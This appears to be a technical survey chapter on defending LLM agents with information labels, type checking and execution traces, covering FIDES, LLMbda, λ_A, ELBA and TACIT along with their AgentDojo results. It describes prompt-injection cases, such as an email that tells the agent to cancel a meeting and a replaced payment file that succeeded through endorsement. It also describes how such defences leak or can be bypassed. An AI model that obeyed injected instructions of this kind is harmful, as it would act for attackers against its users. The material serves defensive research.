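A label is a mark on a value that records whether it derives from secret or untrusted data. It can be a set containing U for untrusted, S for secret, both or neither. When a program combines two values, the result gets every mark that either of them had:

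| First value | Second value | Combined value |
|---|---|---|
| {} (trusted and public) | {U} | {U} |
| {U} | {S} | {U, S} |
| {S} | {S} | {S} |

A more detailed label can list who may read a piece of data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both.

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, keeps such a label for the planner's conversation. If a tool result would add a mark to the conversation, FIDES stores the result in a variable. Otherwise, the result stays visible to the planner. FIDES also uses constrained decoding to limit the reader's answers. A yes-or-no answer can pass on only one bit of untrusted information, so a policy that stops the planner from acting on free text may still let it act on a yes-or-no answer.

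With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. With policy checks on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1.

Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which means that the agent never copies secret data to a public place. Their proof treats the model as deterministic. Explicit secrecy does not cover implicit flows, in which an agent reveals a secret without copying it. For example, if the agent books a specialist only when a medical test is positive, anyone who sees the booking learns the result. They consider the stronger property, noninterference, too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent that may have read a secret from calling any tool with publicly visible effects.

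### LLMbda: the conversation as program state

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) designed LLMbda to track implicit flows too, and to do so for a model that samples its replies. LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which programs define functions and apply them to arguments. Theorists often use the lambda calculus because proofs about it need to consider only a few rules. The main additions are labels and four operations on a conversation, which is a list of messages:

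| Operation | Effect on the conversation | Value returned |
|---|---|---|
| `send e` | Appends the value of `e` | Empty |
| `recv` | Samples a reply from the model and appends it | The result of running the reply as code |
| `fork e` | Runs `e`, then restores the conversation to its earlier state | The value of `e` |
| `clear` | Removes all messages | Empty |

The shorthand `@e` sends a prompt and receives the reply. Because `recv` runs what the model wrote, the same operation can return a single word or carry out a plan with several tool calls. `fork(clear; @p)` gives the model the prompt `p` in an empty conversation, then discards everything except the answer. This has the same effect as a separate reader, so the two-model split doesn't need to be part of the system's architecture.

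Labels spread in three ways:

- The result of an operation gets the marks of its inputs.
- A conversation has a single label that includes the marks of every message sent in it. The model's replies get this label too, since any message may have influenced them.
- The program-counter label, written pc, contains the marks of the data that determined which code is running. Everything computed in a branch gets the marks of the condition that selected the branch.

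The last rule catches implicit flows, but it also requires a restriction on `send`. Suppose a program sends a message only when a secret is true. Adding S to the conversation's label when the message is sent would be accurate, but the conversation would stay public when the secret is false, so the label itself would reveal the secret. LLMbda therefore stops a program that tries to send a message when pc contains a mark that the conversation lacks.

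These checks happen during the run because that is when the model writes some of the code. Types can still rule out some violations before the code starts.

### A program traced by hand

The following program, in simplified notation, picks one of two prepared replies to an email:

```
1  mail  = {U}: "Can we move lunch to Friday?"
2  kind  = fork( clear; @("Is this social or work? " + mail) )
3  reply = if kind = "work" then "I'll check my calendar."
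                            else "See you then."
4  require that reply is trusted
```

Suppose that the conversation begins with one trusted message, the user's request g, and that the model answers "social" with probability 0.8 and "work" with probability 0.2. If it answers "social", the run proceeds as follows:

| Step | pc | Conversation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | {} | {}: g | `mail` = {U}: the email |
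| Line 2, `fork` and `clear` | {} | {}: no messages | – |
| Line 2, send the question | {} | {U}: the question and email | – |
| Line 2, receive and run the reply | {U} | {U}: the question and email, "social" | {U}: "social" |
| Line 2, end of `fork` | {} | {}: g | `kind` = {U}: "social" |
| Line 3, test whether `kind` is "work" | {} | {}: g | {U}: false |
| Line 3, run the `else` branch | {U} | {}: g | `reply` = {U}: "See you then." |
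| Line 4 | {} | {}: g | The run stops |

The programmer wrote both replies, and neither contains a word from the email. But the sender influenced which reply the program picked, so the label {U} is correct. A system that tracked only copied text would have labelled the reply as trusted.

The table also shows that `fork` keeps the label {U} out of the main conversation. If the program had asked its question there, the label would have stayed and made every later reply untrusted, including any plan the model wrote. A ReAct loop has this problem because it puts all tool results in one conversation. Once the loop reads an outside email, nothing the model writes afterward can pass a check for trusted data.

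### The probability of a run

LLMbda defines runs with an operational semantics whose judgements have this form:

pc ⊢ C, e ⇓ C′, V ▷ w, s

This means that if expression e starts in conversation C with program-counter label pc, it can finish in conversation C′ with value V. The list s contains the replies sampled from the model, and w is their joint probability. The first three lines of the example have two possible judgements:

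```
{} ⊢ {}:[g], lines 1–3  ⇓  {}:[g], {U}:"See you then."           ▷ 0.8, ["social"]
{} ⊢ {}:[g], lines 1–3  ⇓  {}:[g], {U}:"I'll check my calendar." ▷ 0.2, ["work"]
```

If a program calls the model several times, w is the product of the probabilities of the replies. If different lists of replies lead to the same final state, LLMbda adds their probabilities. For example, suppose a program asks the model twice for a coin flip that lands heads with probability 0.3, each time inside a `fork`, and returns the number of heads. It returns 1 after heads then tails or tails then heads. Each order has probability 0.21, so the program returns 1 with probability 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42.

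The probabilities of all final states can sum to less than one, so they form a subdistribution. If the "work" branch in the example looped forever, only the first judgement would exist and the total would be 0.8. The missing 0.2 is the probability that the program never reaches a final state. A run that fails a label check has no final state either, so the total for all four lines is zero.

Normalising the probabilities, as PPDL does, would hide the probability that a program doesn't finish. A security proof must account for this probability, because whether a program finishes can depend on a secret. The LLMbda team first tried a similar normalisation, comparing programs only over the runs that finish, and found that it gave the wrong definition.

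### What the noninterference theorem guarantees

Noninterference means that data with a given label cannot affect results without that label. For example, changing the text of an untrusted email should not affect what an observer sees if they can see only trusted values. The model's replies are random, so two runs may differ even if the email has no effect. The theorem therefore compares the probabilities of what the observer sees, which must be exactly the same for both versions of the email if the program always finishes. The same theorem covers secrets, with an observer who sees only public values.

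If the program sometimes fails to finish, the two subdistributions must be compatible. This means that a single subdistribution, with a total of at most one, gives every outcome at least as much probability as either of them does. Suppose a program could return "yes" or "no" after three versions of a secret:

| Secret | "yes" | "no" | No final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
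| Second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The first two are compatible, because 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no" covers both and sums to 1. Their differences could come entirely from which runs failed to finish. The first and third are incompatible, because covering both would require 0.6 for each answer, which sums to 1.2. The theorem rules out any LLMbda program that behaves like this pair.

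Two compatible subdistributions therefore also differ little when most runs finish. Their statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is at most their average probability of not finishing. For the first two secrets, the distance and this average are both 0.1, so the distance equals the theorem's upper bound.

The proof uses a second version of the semantics that skips every computation as soon as it acquires a mark hidden from the observer, and returns an empty value instead. Since this version never uses hidden data, it gives the same probabilities for both inputs. It also gives every visible outcome at least as much probability as the real program does, because skipping a computation can only help a program finish. Its probabilities therefore form the single subdistribution that the definition of compatibility requires.

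The theorem applies to every program in the language, including code the model writes during the run, and it does not assume the model resists manipulation. Garby, Gordon and Sands checked the proof with Lean, a proof assistant like Rocq. They also wrote their interpreter in Lean and proved that its results follow the probabilities in the semantics, provided the model's replies follow the assumed distribution. A separate function supplies these replies, so the interpreter can also rerun a program with replies fixed in advance. The proof does not cover the network request to the model.

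### Where the guarantee stops

An observer who can tell whether a program finished may learn something about a secret. For example, a program could loop forever if a medical test is positive and return a fixed message otherwise. The theorem allows this program because every run that finishes returns the same message, but the absence of a message reveals the result. This is why the theorem is called termination-insensitive. The theorem also doesn't cover information revealed by timing, because the final state doesn't record how long a run took.

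A second difficulty is that useful programs sometimes have to act on untrusted data, and a stricter rule would not help with this. The traced program can never send its reply, although letting a sender choose between two harmless sentences seems acceptable. For such cases, LLMbda provides `endorse`, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. If line 3 tests an endorsed copy of `kind`, the reply gets the label {} and passes the check. The sender can then influence one bit, the choice between the two replies. With n prepared replies, the sender could influence at most log₂ n bits, which is three bits for eight replies.

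The limit depends on the fixed set of replies, because `endorse` can relabel any value. A program that endorsed the whole email would let the sender's text pass as trusted. The team describes two optional safeguards. One endorses only values from a fixed list, and the other prevents a program from endorsing a value derived from one it has already endorsed. They have not proved a formal guarantee for either.

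The language restricts endorsement in two ways. Endorsing a value removes U but not S. And if untrusted data determined which code is running, pc adds U back to the result, so an attacker whose text becomes code cannot use `endorse` to make the result trusted. By a second theorem, secrets stay protected whatever an attacker puts in the untrusted inputs and whatever the program endorses. This guarantee does not extend to trusted results, which can depend on any data the program has endorsed.

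Both theorems also take the labels as given. If a developer labels a public web page as trusted, text from that page can pass every check. The developer must also put the checks in the right places. In one of the team's examples, an agent reads an email to send a meeting reminder, and the email contains an instruction to cancel the meeting instead. The `send_email` function requires a trusted subject and body, and the agent sends the reminder as intended. But the policy allows the recipient's address to come from the email, so the theorem does not guarantee that the reminder reaches the right person. LLMbda also models tools and data sources as functions inside the program, and the team lists real interactions with outside systems as future work.

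### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark that most of these systems use. The benchmark contains 97 tasks for agents with tools, in settings such as email, banking and travel, and 629 security tests, each of which pairs a task with an attack. It measures utility as the share of user tasks an agent completes and security as the share of attacks that fail.

Garby, Gordon and Sands wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on the banking tasks. A model first writes a program for the user's request and tries it out on invented data, with tools that change nothing. If the program fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. It then writes a final version for the real account. The trial runs use invented data because an error message from a run on real data could be untrusted, which would make the next program untrusted too. The model may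 include `endorse` in its programs, but it has to choose where before it receives any untrusted data.

The banking set has 16 tasks and 9 attacks, which make 144 pairs. The team ran each pair three times with each of three models, or 1,296 attacked runs in all. They also ran CaMeL with two of the models, with its policy checks on and off:

| Agent and model | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attacks resisted |
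|---|---|---|---|
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 65.0% | 430 of 432 |
| Randori, Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 63.4% | 432 of 432 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 59.5% | 432 of 432 |
| Randori without `endorse`, Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% | 60.2% | 432 of 432 |
| Randori without `endorse`, MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 56.2% | 432 of 432 |
| CaMeL without checks, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL without checks, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 72.2% | 378 of 382 |
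| CaMeL with checks, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 30.0% | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL with checks, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 41.5% | 357 of 357 |

Without attacks, policy checks roughly halved CaMeL's utility, while Randori, whose checks are always on, scored about the same as CaMeL without checks. But there are only 16 tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals for these scores extend about 20 points or more in each direction, so the true difference between the two could be sizeable. Under attack, MiMo-v2.5's task completion rate was 12.7 points lower with Randori than with CaMeL without checks, and the confidence intervals barely overlap. Many of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, and the table includes only those that did.

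Part of Randori's advantage over the checked CaMeL comes from its ability to endorse data rather than from better data tracking. Removing `endorse` lowered its utility without attacks by 10 to 13 points, though it stayed well above 37.5%. The team also gave Randori a less strict subset of CaMeL's policies, which may account for part of the remaining gap.

The security results need a similar qualification, because only 47 of the 144 pairs test the labels. In the other 97, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. For instance, a program that summarizes recent payments contains no call that sends money. Writing the program before reading any data is usually enough to stop such attacks. On the 47 pairs that test the labels, attacks succeeded in 2 of Randori's 423 runs. Even stopping every attack on those pairs would show only that the true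 resistance rate is probably above about 92%.

The attacks were also fixed in advance, and *AgentDojo* describes its original attacks as relatively simple. The theorem is more informative here because it covers every possible text, though only for programs that do not endorse that text. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, may be harder for systems of this kind. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn has longer tasks in which third-party instructions can be helpful, so an agent cannot treat all outside text as data.

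Both successful attacks were runs of the same pair, with GPT-5.2. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. To do what the user asked, the program had to endorse details from the file before they could reach the payment tool. The endorsed details then counted as trusted, and the theorem about trusted results no longer applied. The theorem about secrets still held, but the attack didn't need to reveal a secret.

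Removing `endorse` blocked this attack, but it would also block payment of a genuine bill. The attack and the bill come from the same file and have the same label, so no rule about labels can tell them apart. An attack of the same kind succeeded in the CaMeL developers' evaluation, and they placed it outside the threats their system is meant to stop. The user's request let the file's author decide whom to pay, and the interpreter carried out that decision.

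## Checking agent programs before they run

LLMbda checks labels while a program runs, so a program that breaks a rule on its third email may already have sent the first two. A type checker examines the whole program before it runs and rejects it if any line could break a rule. This works only for rules that can be checked without knowing what data the program will handle.

### What a type checker knows

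A type describes the kind of value that an expression produces, such as a whole number, a text, or a function that turns a text into a number. The checker compares the type of each value with the type that the surrounding code expects. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, give an example with a balance of 100. A model has to write code that subtracts 50 and returns the new balance as a whole number. In simplified notation, it writes:

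```
balance = balance - 50
"remaining: " + balance
```

The last line returns text instead of a number. If the code ran line by line, the subtraction would take effect before the error was found, and a second attempt would subtract another 50. LACUNA compiles the code in Scala, a typed programming language. The compiler rejects both lines together, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again.

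Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that checking a program before it runs covers every input, not only those tried in testing. The check also adds no monitoring work during the run.

A model call is harder to type because nobody can predict what text the model will return. The simplest solution is to treat the model as an unknown function from string to string, written Str → Str. The checker then assumes only that the reply is a string, so whatever it proves holds for every possible reply, including one that an attacker has influenced. It cannot prove that a reply is true or relevant.

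### λ_A: a meaning for configuration files

Many frameworks let developers describe an agent in a configuration file, a list of settings such as the model, its instructions and its tools. The framework's documentation explains informally what each setting does. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, gives these files an exact meaning by translating them into a typed lambda calculus. It has eleven constructs, including ordinary functions, pairs and random choice. These matter most for agents:

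| Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `lam p θ` | Calls the model with instructions `p` and settings `θ` |
| `tool[f]` | Calls the outside function `f` |
| `case` | Chooses a branch according to a label |
| `fix_n e` | Repeats `e`, with a limit of `n` |
| `guard e P` | Returns the result of `e` only if it passes the test `P` |
| `mem e σ` | Gives `e` a store `σ` for data it needs later |

One of Liu's examples is the configuration of a coding assistant that runs a ReAct loop. It names the model qwen3-max, a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 20 steps, a memory and three tools called `sum`, `improve` and `terminate`. In simplified notation, it becomes this term:

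```
mem (fix_20 (λself. λx.
       let t = (lam p θ) x in
       case t of
         sum       ⇒ self (x + result of sum)
         improve   ⇒ self (x + result of improve)
         terminate ⇒ x
    )) σ
```

Here `x` is the history so far and `self` is the loop itself. The term leaves out the parser that turns the model's string into one of the three labels. Two rules define the loop:

```
fix_0 e v  →  v
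fix_n e v  →  e (fix_(n−1) e) v       if n is above 0
```

Each use of the second rule, called an unfolding, runs the loop's body once and passes it a copy of the loop as `self`, with the limit reduced by one. If the model picks `sum`, `improve` and then `terminate`, the loop unfolds three times, with limits of 20, 19 and 18, and returns the history. If the model never picks `terminate`, the first rule returns the history after 20 unfoldings.

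The two endings return the same kind of value, so the code that receives it cannot distinguish a finished task from one that ran out of steps. Liu's introduction to the calculus describes `fix_0` as an undefined term on which the program gets stuck, but the proofs use the rule shown here.

### Type safety

The type safety theorem states that a well-typed term either produces a value of its type or stops at a failed `guard`. The proof combines progress, which means that an unfinished term can always take another step unless a `guard` has failed, and preservation, which means that a step never changes the term's type. Liu reports checking 42 theorems, including these, with the proof assistant Rocq.

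The proofs assume that every model and tool call returns a result. Real requests can time out, and a parser can receive text that matches none of its labels. A developer has to handle both cases before the theorem applies.

The theory also covers only deterministic calls, at a temperature of zero. This excludes the coding assistant, whose temperature is 0.7. Liu defends the restriction by noting that 72% of the configurations that specify a temperature set it to 0.3 or less, but a model at 0.3 still samples. Type safety should still hold with random replies, since the argument doesn't depend on which string the model returns. The laws for simplifying pipelines would need more work, because they treat two pipelines as equivalent if they give the same output for every input. With random replies, they would have to compare distributions of outputs instead.

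### Testing the bound of n steps

Under Liu's termination theorem, `fix_n` finishes after at most n unfoldings if each model and tool call finishes. The proof assumes that the body uses `self` at most once per unfolding. The total is then at most n, because the first unfolding leaves a loop that can unfold at most n − 1 times.

The typing rules do not enforce this assumption. They require only that the body turn a function of type τ → τ into another function of that type, and the ordinary rules for variables allow a program to use `self` as often as it likes. This body is therefore well typed:

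```
λself. λx. self (self (model x))
```

Let U(n) be the number of unfoldings with limit n. The body unfolds once and then calls a loop with limit n − 1 twice:

U(0) = 0 and U(n) = 1 + 2 × U(n − 1), so U(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

| Limit n | Unfoldings with one use of `self` | Unfoldings with two uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 |

The program still halts, because every call to `self` has a lower limit than the call that made it. The theorem would also be correct if it counted how deeply the calls are nested instead of how many there are. But it does not support the cost bound that Liu derives from it:

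total cost ≤ n × (cost of the most expensive call)

The formula gives a maximum cost of $0.20 for an agent with 20 steps and a price of $0.01 per model call, but the body above would cost about $10,486. The program is artificial, but an agent that splits a task in two and calls itself on each half has the same structure.

A ReAct loop like the coding assistant's uses `self` at most once in each branch, so its limit on steps is sound. The result would extend to all terms under a stricter typing rule that allowed `self` at most once on each path through the body.

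Even for a ReAct loop, the cost formula needs correcting, because a step can contain both a model call and a tool call. Liu's own test allows two calls per step, so an agent with 20 steps could make at most 40 calls, and it made 15. Two other agents made 8 of a possible 20 calls and 3 of a possible 10. The price of a call also rises during a ReAct loop, because each step adds a tool result to the history that the model reads at the next step.

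An agent program needs a separate limit on retries. If an agent may repeat each of its 20 model calls up to three times after an error, it can make up to 80 calls. *LLMEffect A Type System for Securing LLM API Boundaries* (2026) proposes a type system that sets separate bounds for productive steps and for loops that recover from errors.

### A survey of 835 configurations

Liu turned the calculus into a linter for configuration files and ran it on 835 agent configurations from GitHub. The linter found 786 (94.1%) structurally incomplete, meaning the file alone does not define a complete λ_A term. It found no `terminate` tool in 483 files, no instructions in 282 and no model in 51.

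More than half of the files were for CrewAI, a framework whose developers usually define tools in Python, so those files are incomplete by design and the 94% is not the share of agents that are faulty. A refined version of the rule showed that, of the 483 files without `terminate`, 300 relied on the framework to stop them, 95 had a step limit and 88 had neither.

Liu inspected 50 of the linter's reports on files from other frameworks to estimate its precision, the share of its reports that are correct. The setting was missing in 27 cases (54%), while Python code or an environment variable supplied it in the other 23. Only 39% of the reports of missing instructions were right. The sample contains 14 reports about step limits, although the survey counted only one such error, so it may have included warnings as well.

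Precision rose sharply when the linter could also read the accompanying Python code:

| Sample | Configuration files only | With Python code |
|---|---|---|
| 50 reports | 54% | 96% |
| 175 reports | 51% | 100% |

The 100% is less certain than the 96%, because Liu judged the CrewAI reports in the larger sample from knowledge of the framework, without inspecting each file. The linter also caught all 42 faults that Liu planted in working configurations, but these were faults its rules cover, such as a missing model.

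Another theorem is that every configuration the linter marks as an error has a defect. The false alarms don't contradict it, because the theorem is about the term that the compiler makes from the file, and that term is not the program that runs if half the agent is in Python. One step of the proof is also doubtful. It treats a model call without instructions as undefined behaviour, although the calculus accepts an empty string as instructions and a model can answer a user's question without any.

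### Language-based agent control

λ_A describes agents that a person has configured. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, also type-check the code that a model writes during a run. Their implementation, ELBA, uses Haskell, a language whose types distinguish pure calculations from actions that affect the outside world. A call to an agent proceeds as follows:

1. The developer's program states the task, the functions the agent may use and the type of result it needs.
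2. The model writes a Haskell expression.
3. The type checker compares the expression with the required type. If they don't match, ELBA sends the compiler's error message to the model, which tries again up to a limit.
4. If they match, the expression runs in place of the call.

The expression can call sub-agents, each of which receives its instructions and some data as two texts. A sub-agent may use the same functions as its parent, and ELBA checks its code in the same way. An agent therefore cannot get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden part of a task.

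Zhou and colleagues prove that adding agents to a typed language preserves every property that its types guarantee about a program's tool calls. They replace each agent call with an ordinary function that gets code from the model, checks it and runs it. This produces a program in the original language, so the original guarantees apply. The model can be any function, even an adversarial one. The proof ignores randomness, which they consider irrelevant to these properties.

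The proof assumes a limit on how deeply agents can nest. As in λ_A, the number of model calls can exceed this limit. If every agent starts two sub-agents, a depth of n allows 2ⁿ − 1 calls. A Haskell program can also loop forever, and Zhou and colleagues suggest termination guarantees as one of the possible extensions. LACUNA also lets agents call agents, and it can check an optional depth limit during the run. Zhao and colleagues remark that a difficult task and an accidental infinite recursion can look the same from outside.

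### A bibliography without invented entries

Suppose that a developer wants an agent to write a bibliography but not to invent references. The agent may use only two functions, which look like this in simplified notation:

```
search : Str → BibIO (list of Trusted Bib)
write  : list of Trusted Bib → BibIO ()
```

A `Bib` is a bibliographic record, and a `Trusted Bib` is one that came from a trusted database. `BibIO` is the type of actions that use only the permitted functions. The module that defines `Trusted` does not export the means of creating such a value, so the agent's code can obtain one only by calling `search`. The type checker then treats possible programs like this:

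| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| Write a record for "Smith, 2021" from memory | Rejected, because the record is a plain `Bib` |
| Search for two topics, join the lists and write them | Accepted |
| Search, make a new record with a different year and write it | Rejected, because the new record is a plain `Bib` |

The checker needs no information about Smith. It rejects the first program even if the reference happens to be correct, because the program did not get that reference from the database.

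Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 computer science topics with Claude Sonnet 5. They counted a citation as invented if its authors, year or DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) were wrong. ELBA produced no invented citations among 925, while an ordinary agent with a web search tool produced 19 among 1,002. The ordinary agent wrote its citations itself and used 65 times as many input tokens as ELBA. The agents differ in their tools as well as in type checking, so an untyped agent with a function that copies records from a database might also make few mistakes, but only the typed version rules them out, provided the database is correct.

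### Results on AgentDojo

To guard against prompt injection, ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library that tracks labels. The type of the agent's program ensures that it can reach the outside world only through LIO's functions, so no action can avoid the label check. But LIO checks the labels while the program runs, so a program can pass the type checker and still stop halfway. For example, a program that fetches an untrusted web page and then writes to the user passes the type checker, but LIO stops it at the write.

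Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on the 21 Slack tasks in AgentDojo. The table shows how many tasks each completed without attacks:

| Model | ELBA, policies on | CaMeL, policies on | ELBA, policies off | CaMeL, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

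With policies on, ELBA completed 37 tasks across the four models and CaMeL completed 20. Each total comes from only 21 tasks, but ELBA's lead was clearer in the larger set of 105 task-attack pairs. With the simplest attack wording, ELBA completed 43 to 52 tasks and CaMeL 23 to 30. ELBA completed more partly because its agents can write new code after reading some data, while CaMeL writes its whole plan in advance. This also makes ELBA about three times slower. The two systems enforce different policies, which may explain part of the gap in completed tasks.

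Both systems resisted every attack with every model, even with policies off, so the benchmark's attacks could not show whether the policies work. The team therefore simulated a model that always obeys the attacker. Whenever the data for a sub-agent contained an attack, they deleted the sub-agent's real instructions and left only the attacker's text. They ran the 105 pairs seven times with each model:

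| Model | Attacks resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, policies on | Attacks resisted, policies off | Tasks completed, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 47.8% | 57.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 42.4% | 62.6% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 46.0% | 84.5% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 40.0% | 73.5% | 67.2% |

AgentDojo counted 29 of the 2,940 runs as successful attacks because the agent opened a certain web address. The team reviewed these runs by hand and found that the visits revealed nothing and triggered no forbidden action, so the table lists them as resisted.

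This is better evidence than the original attacks provide, because the result no longer depends on how well a model recognises an attack. The policies blocked every attack, but the share of completed tasks fell by 23 to 33 percentage points.

### Why retries belong inside the language

A type system can only check code written in its own language. Developers often use a separate script to start an agent, inspect the result and try again if something went wrong. Zhou and colleagues argue that this script should be subject to the same policy as the agent.

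Suppose an agent reads an untrusted web page and returns a poor summary. A Python script outside the system then copies the summary into a new prompt to get a better summary. The copy is a string without a label, so the system treats the second attempt as trusted, even though the page's author may have influenced it. If the retry loop is written in Haskell with LIO, the summary keeps its label, and the second attempt has no more authority than the first.

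Retrying is simpler after a type error than after a runtime failure, because none of the rejected code has run. A retry after a runtime failure could send the same message twice. ELBA automatically retries only after type errors.

### What type checking costs

Someone has to express the policy as types. The bibliography policy takes one hidden constructor, but a rule such as "share this only with people who need it" has no obvious type. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that each agent needs its own typed environment, although parts of it can be reused. A model could write the rules instead. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, and it reports that rules extracted by a model contain defects. Without one of the compiler's checks on the rules, attacks succeeded in 14.3%, 2.1% and 7.3% of the pairs in three AgentDojo suites.

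Some policies also block legitimate tasks even when their rules are correct. *NOMOS* considers a rule that lets an agent act only on targets the user has named. The rule rarely interferes with payments, where the user normally names the recipient, but it is too restrictive for open-ended messaging, where the agent often has to find out from other messages whom to contact.

The guarantee also depends on trusted software. In TACIT, the system that Odersky and colleagues built in Scala, this includes the compiler, the program that runs the code and a library through which all actions pass. TACIT wraps secret data in a type called `Classified` and lets the agent apply only pure functions to it, which cannot write files or use the network. In simplified notation:

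```
secret.map(s => length of s)                      accepted
secret.map(s => { file.write(s); length of s })   rejected
```

The compiler rejects the second line because the function's type records that it uses `file`. The result of the first line stays wrapped, so the agent cannot read even the length. But full Scala has features, including unchecked casts, that can hide such a use from the type system, so TACIT has to forbid them in the agent's code. Library authors may still use them in modules they mark as safe, and the compiler does not verify that label. Exceptions can also leak information, but ruling them out with types is impractical, so TACIT contains them during the run.

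The model must also be able to write code that the checker accepts. The strong models in ELBA's tests rarely had trouble with this, needing an average of 0.13 retries per run and reaching the limit in only 7 of 2,688 runs. In LACUNA's test on research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated code, with an average of 0.7 retries per question. Neither result is much evidence of how well models small enough to run on a laptop would do. The STA team avoided relying on the model to follow a format because of these small models.

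A well-typed action can still be wrong. If the model in the balance example had subtracted 500 and returned the result, the compiler would have accepted the code. More precise types can exclude some of these mistakes, for instance by requiring the balance to be non-negative, but subtracting 5 would still pass. Likewise, the bibliography agent could search for the wrong topic and list real papers unrelated to the user's question.

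## What an execution trace shows

A type checker can accept an agent that searches for the wrong topic. Finding out what went wrong in such a run requires a trace, which is a record of the run's inputs, sampled outputs, branches and tool results.

### What the Structured Thoughts Automaton stores

STA keeps a stack for each prompt in the program. Whenever the program reaches a prompt, the interpreter pushes the completed questionnaire onto that prompt's stack, or several if a mapped channel created them. Each questionnaire is a document containing the data that channels copied in and the text that the model wrote. The run that explained compilers would leave three stacks, for `initial`, `edit` and `submit`, with one document each.

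Vanderbruggen and colleagues claim that the program, its input and these stacks are enough to fully reconstruct the execution. But separate stacks do not directly record the order of events. Suppose a program starts at prompt A, A and B can each follow either prompt, and both stacks end up with two documents. The program could have visited the prompts in the order AABB, ABAB or ABBA. A reader can tell which order occurred only if the documents include the model's choice of the next prompt. The published transcripts end with that choice. If the stacks keep it too, a reader can start at the entry point and follow the choices, taking the oldest unused document from the current prompt's stack at each step.

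A reader can also recover the text the model received, because the interpreter generates the header from the program and the document supplies the rest. The reader needs the same version of AutoCog that ran the program, since a later version might word the header differently.

But the program, input and stacks do not show which model and settings produced the text. The published Python code runs one STA program on the same question with GPT-3.5 and then with LLaMA. It selects the model and sets its temperature and token limits outside the STA program. Even the limits on lists are placeholders that the Python code fills in before AutoCog parses the program. The documents, as the paper describes them, also omit the scores of rejected branches, so a reader cannot tell whether `submit` scored slightly or much higher than the alternatives. The claim therefore holds for finding out what happened,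 but reproducing the text would require more information.

### Reading, replaying and regenerating

People use traces for three purposes, which require different records:

| Purpose | What runs again | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading what happened | Nothing | Inputs, outputs and branches, in order |
| Replaying the run | The interpreter, with recorded replies | The exact program, every model reply and every tool result |
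| Regenerating the outputs | The interpreter and the model | The model's weights, all settings and random seeds, and the software and hardware that ran it |

Regeneration also requires the tools to return the same results, or the interpreter to use recorded ones. A replay must use recorded results even if the tools would return the same ones, because calling them again could repeat an action such as sending an email.

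*Workflow as Knowledge* (Quinto, Rozzi and Zanitti, 2026) proposes building part of this distinction into a pipeline language. A `derive` step is an ordinary calculation that software can repeat. An `infer` step requests a judgment from a model, and the interpreter stores the answer with a snapshot of everything the model had access to. If a later step uses that answer, the record links that step to the answer. When a reviewer overturns a judgment, the system keeps the old record, adds a new one and recalculates the results that depended on the overturned judgment.

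For example, counting the unanswered questions on a list is a `derive` step, while deciding which still matter is an `infer` step. The programmer has to choose between the two, and the choice is not always obvious. The proposal has no implementation or evaluation. Quinto and colleagues caution that keeping records does not by itself make a result reproducible or an audit good.

### Exact replay

Replay works because the interpreter is deterministic. In LLMbda, the calculus that tracks labels through conversations, the interpreter takes a program and an oracle that supplies the model's replies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that drawing an oracle at random from the model's distribution and then running the interpreter gives the same distribution of results as the probabilistic rules of the calculus.

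Once a run has finished, its recorded replies can serve as the oracle for a replay. The interpreter then takes the same branches and computes the same values, however improbable the replies were. This holds only for the same program, because each reply was generated for a particular prompt. If a programmer changes the prompt in the second call, the first recorded reply is still valid, but the second is a reply to the old prompt.

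A more compact record would keep the random numbers that go into Simmons's sampling function instead of the replies. But then a small change in the probabilities can change the text. Suppose "mat" covers the range from 0 to 0.5, "sofa" comes next, and the recorded number is 0.49995, so the sampler picks "mat". If the model's arithmetic later gives "mat" a probability of 0.4999, the sampler picks "sofa" for the same number, and the text continues from there. Replaying recorded replies avoids this problem because the model does not run.

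### Why temperature zero is not enough

Greedy decoding often gives different text when repeated, even though it uses no random numbers, because the computer rounds its arithmetic and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, each 4 disappears in rounding and the result is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1000 and 8, and their sum of 1008 rounds to 1010.

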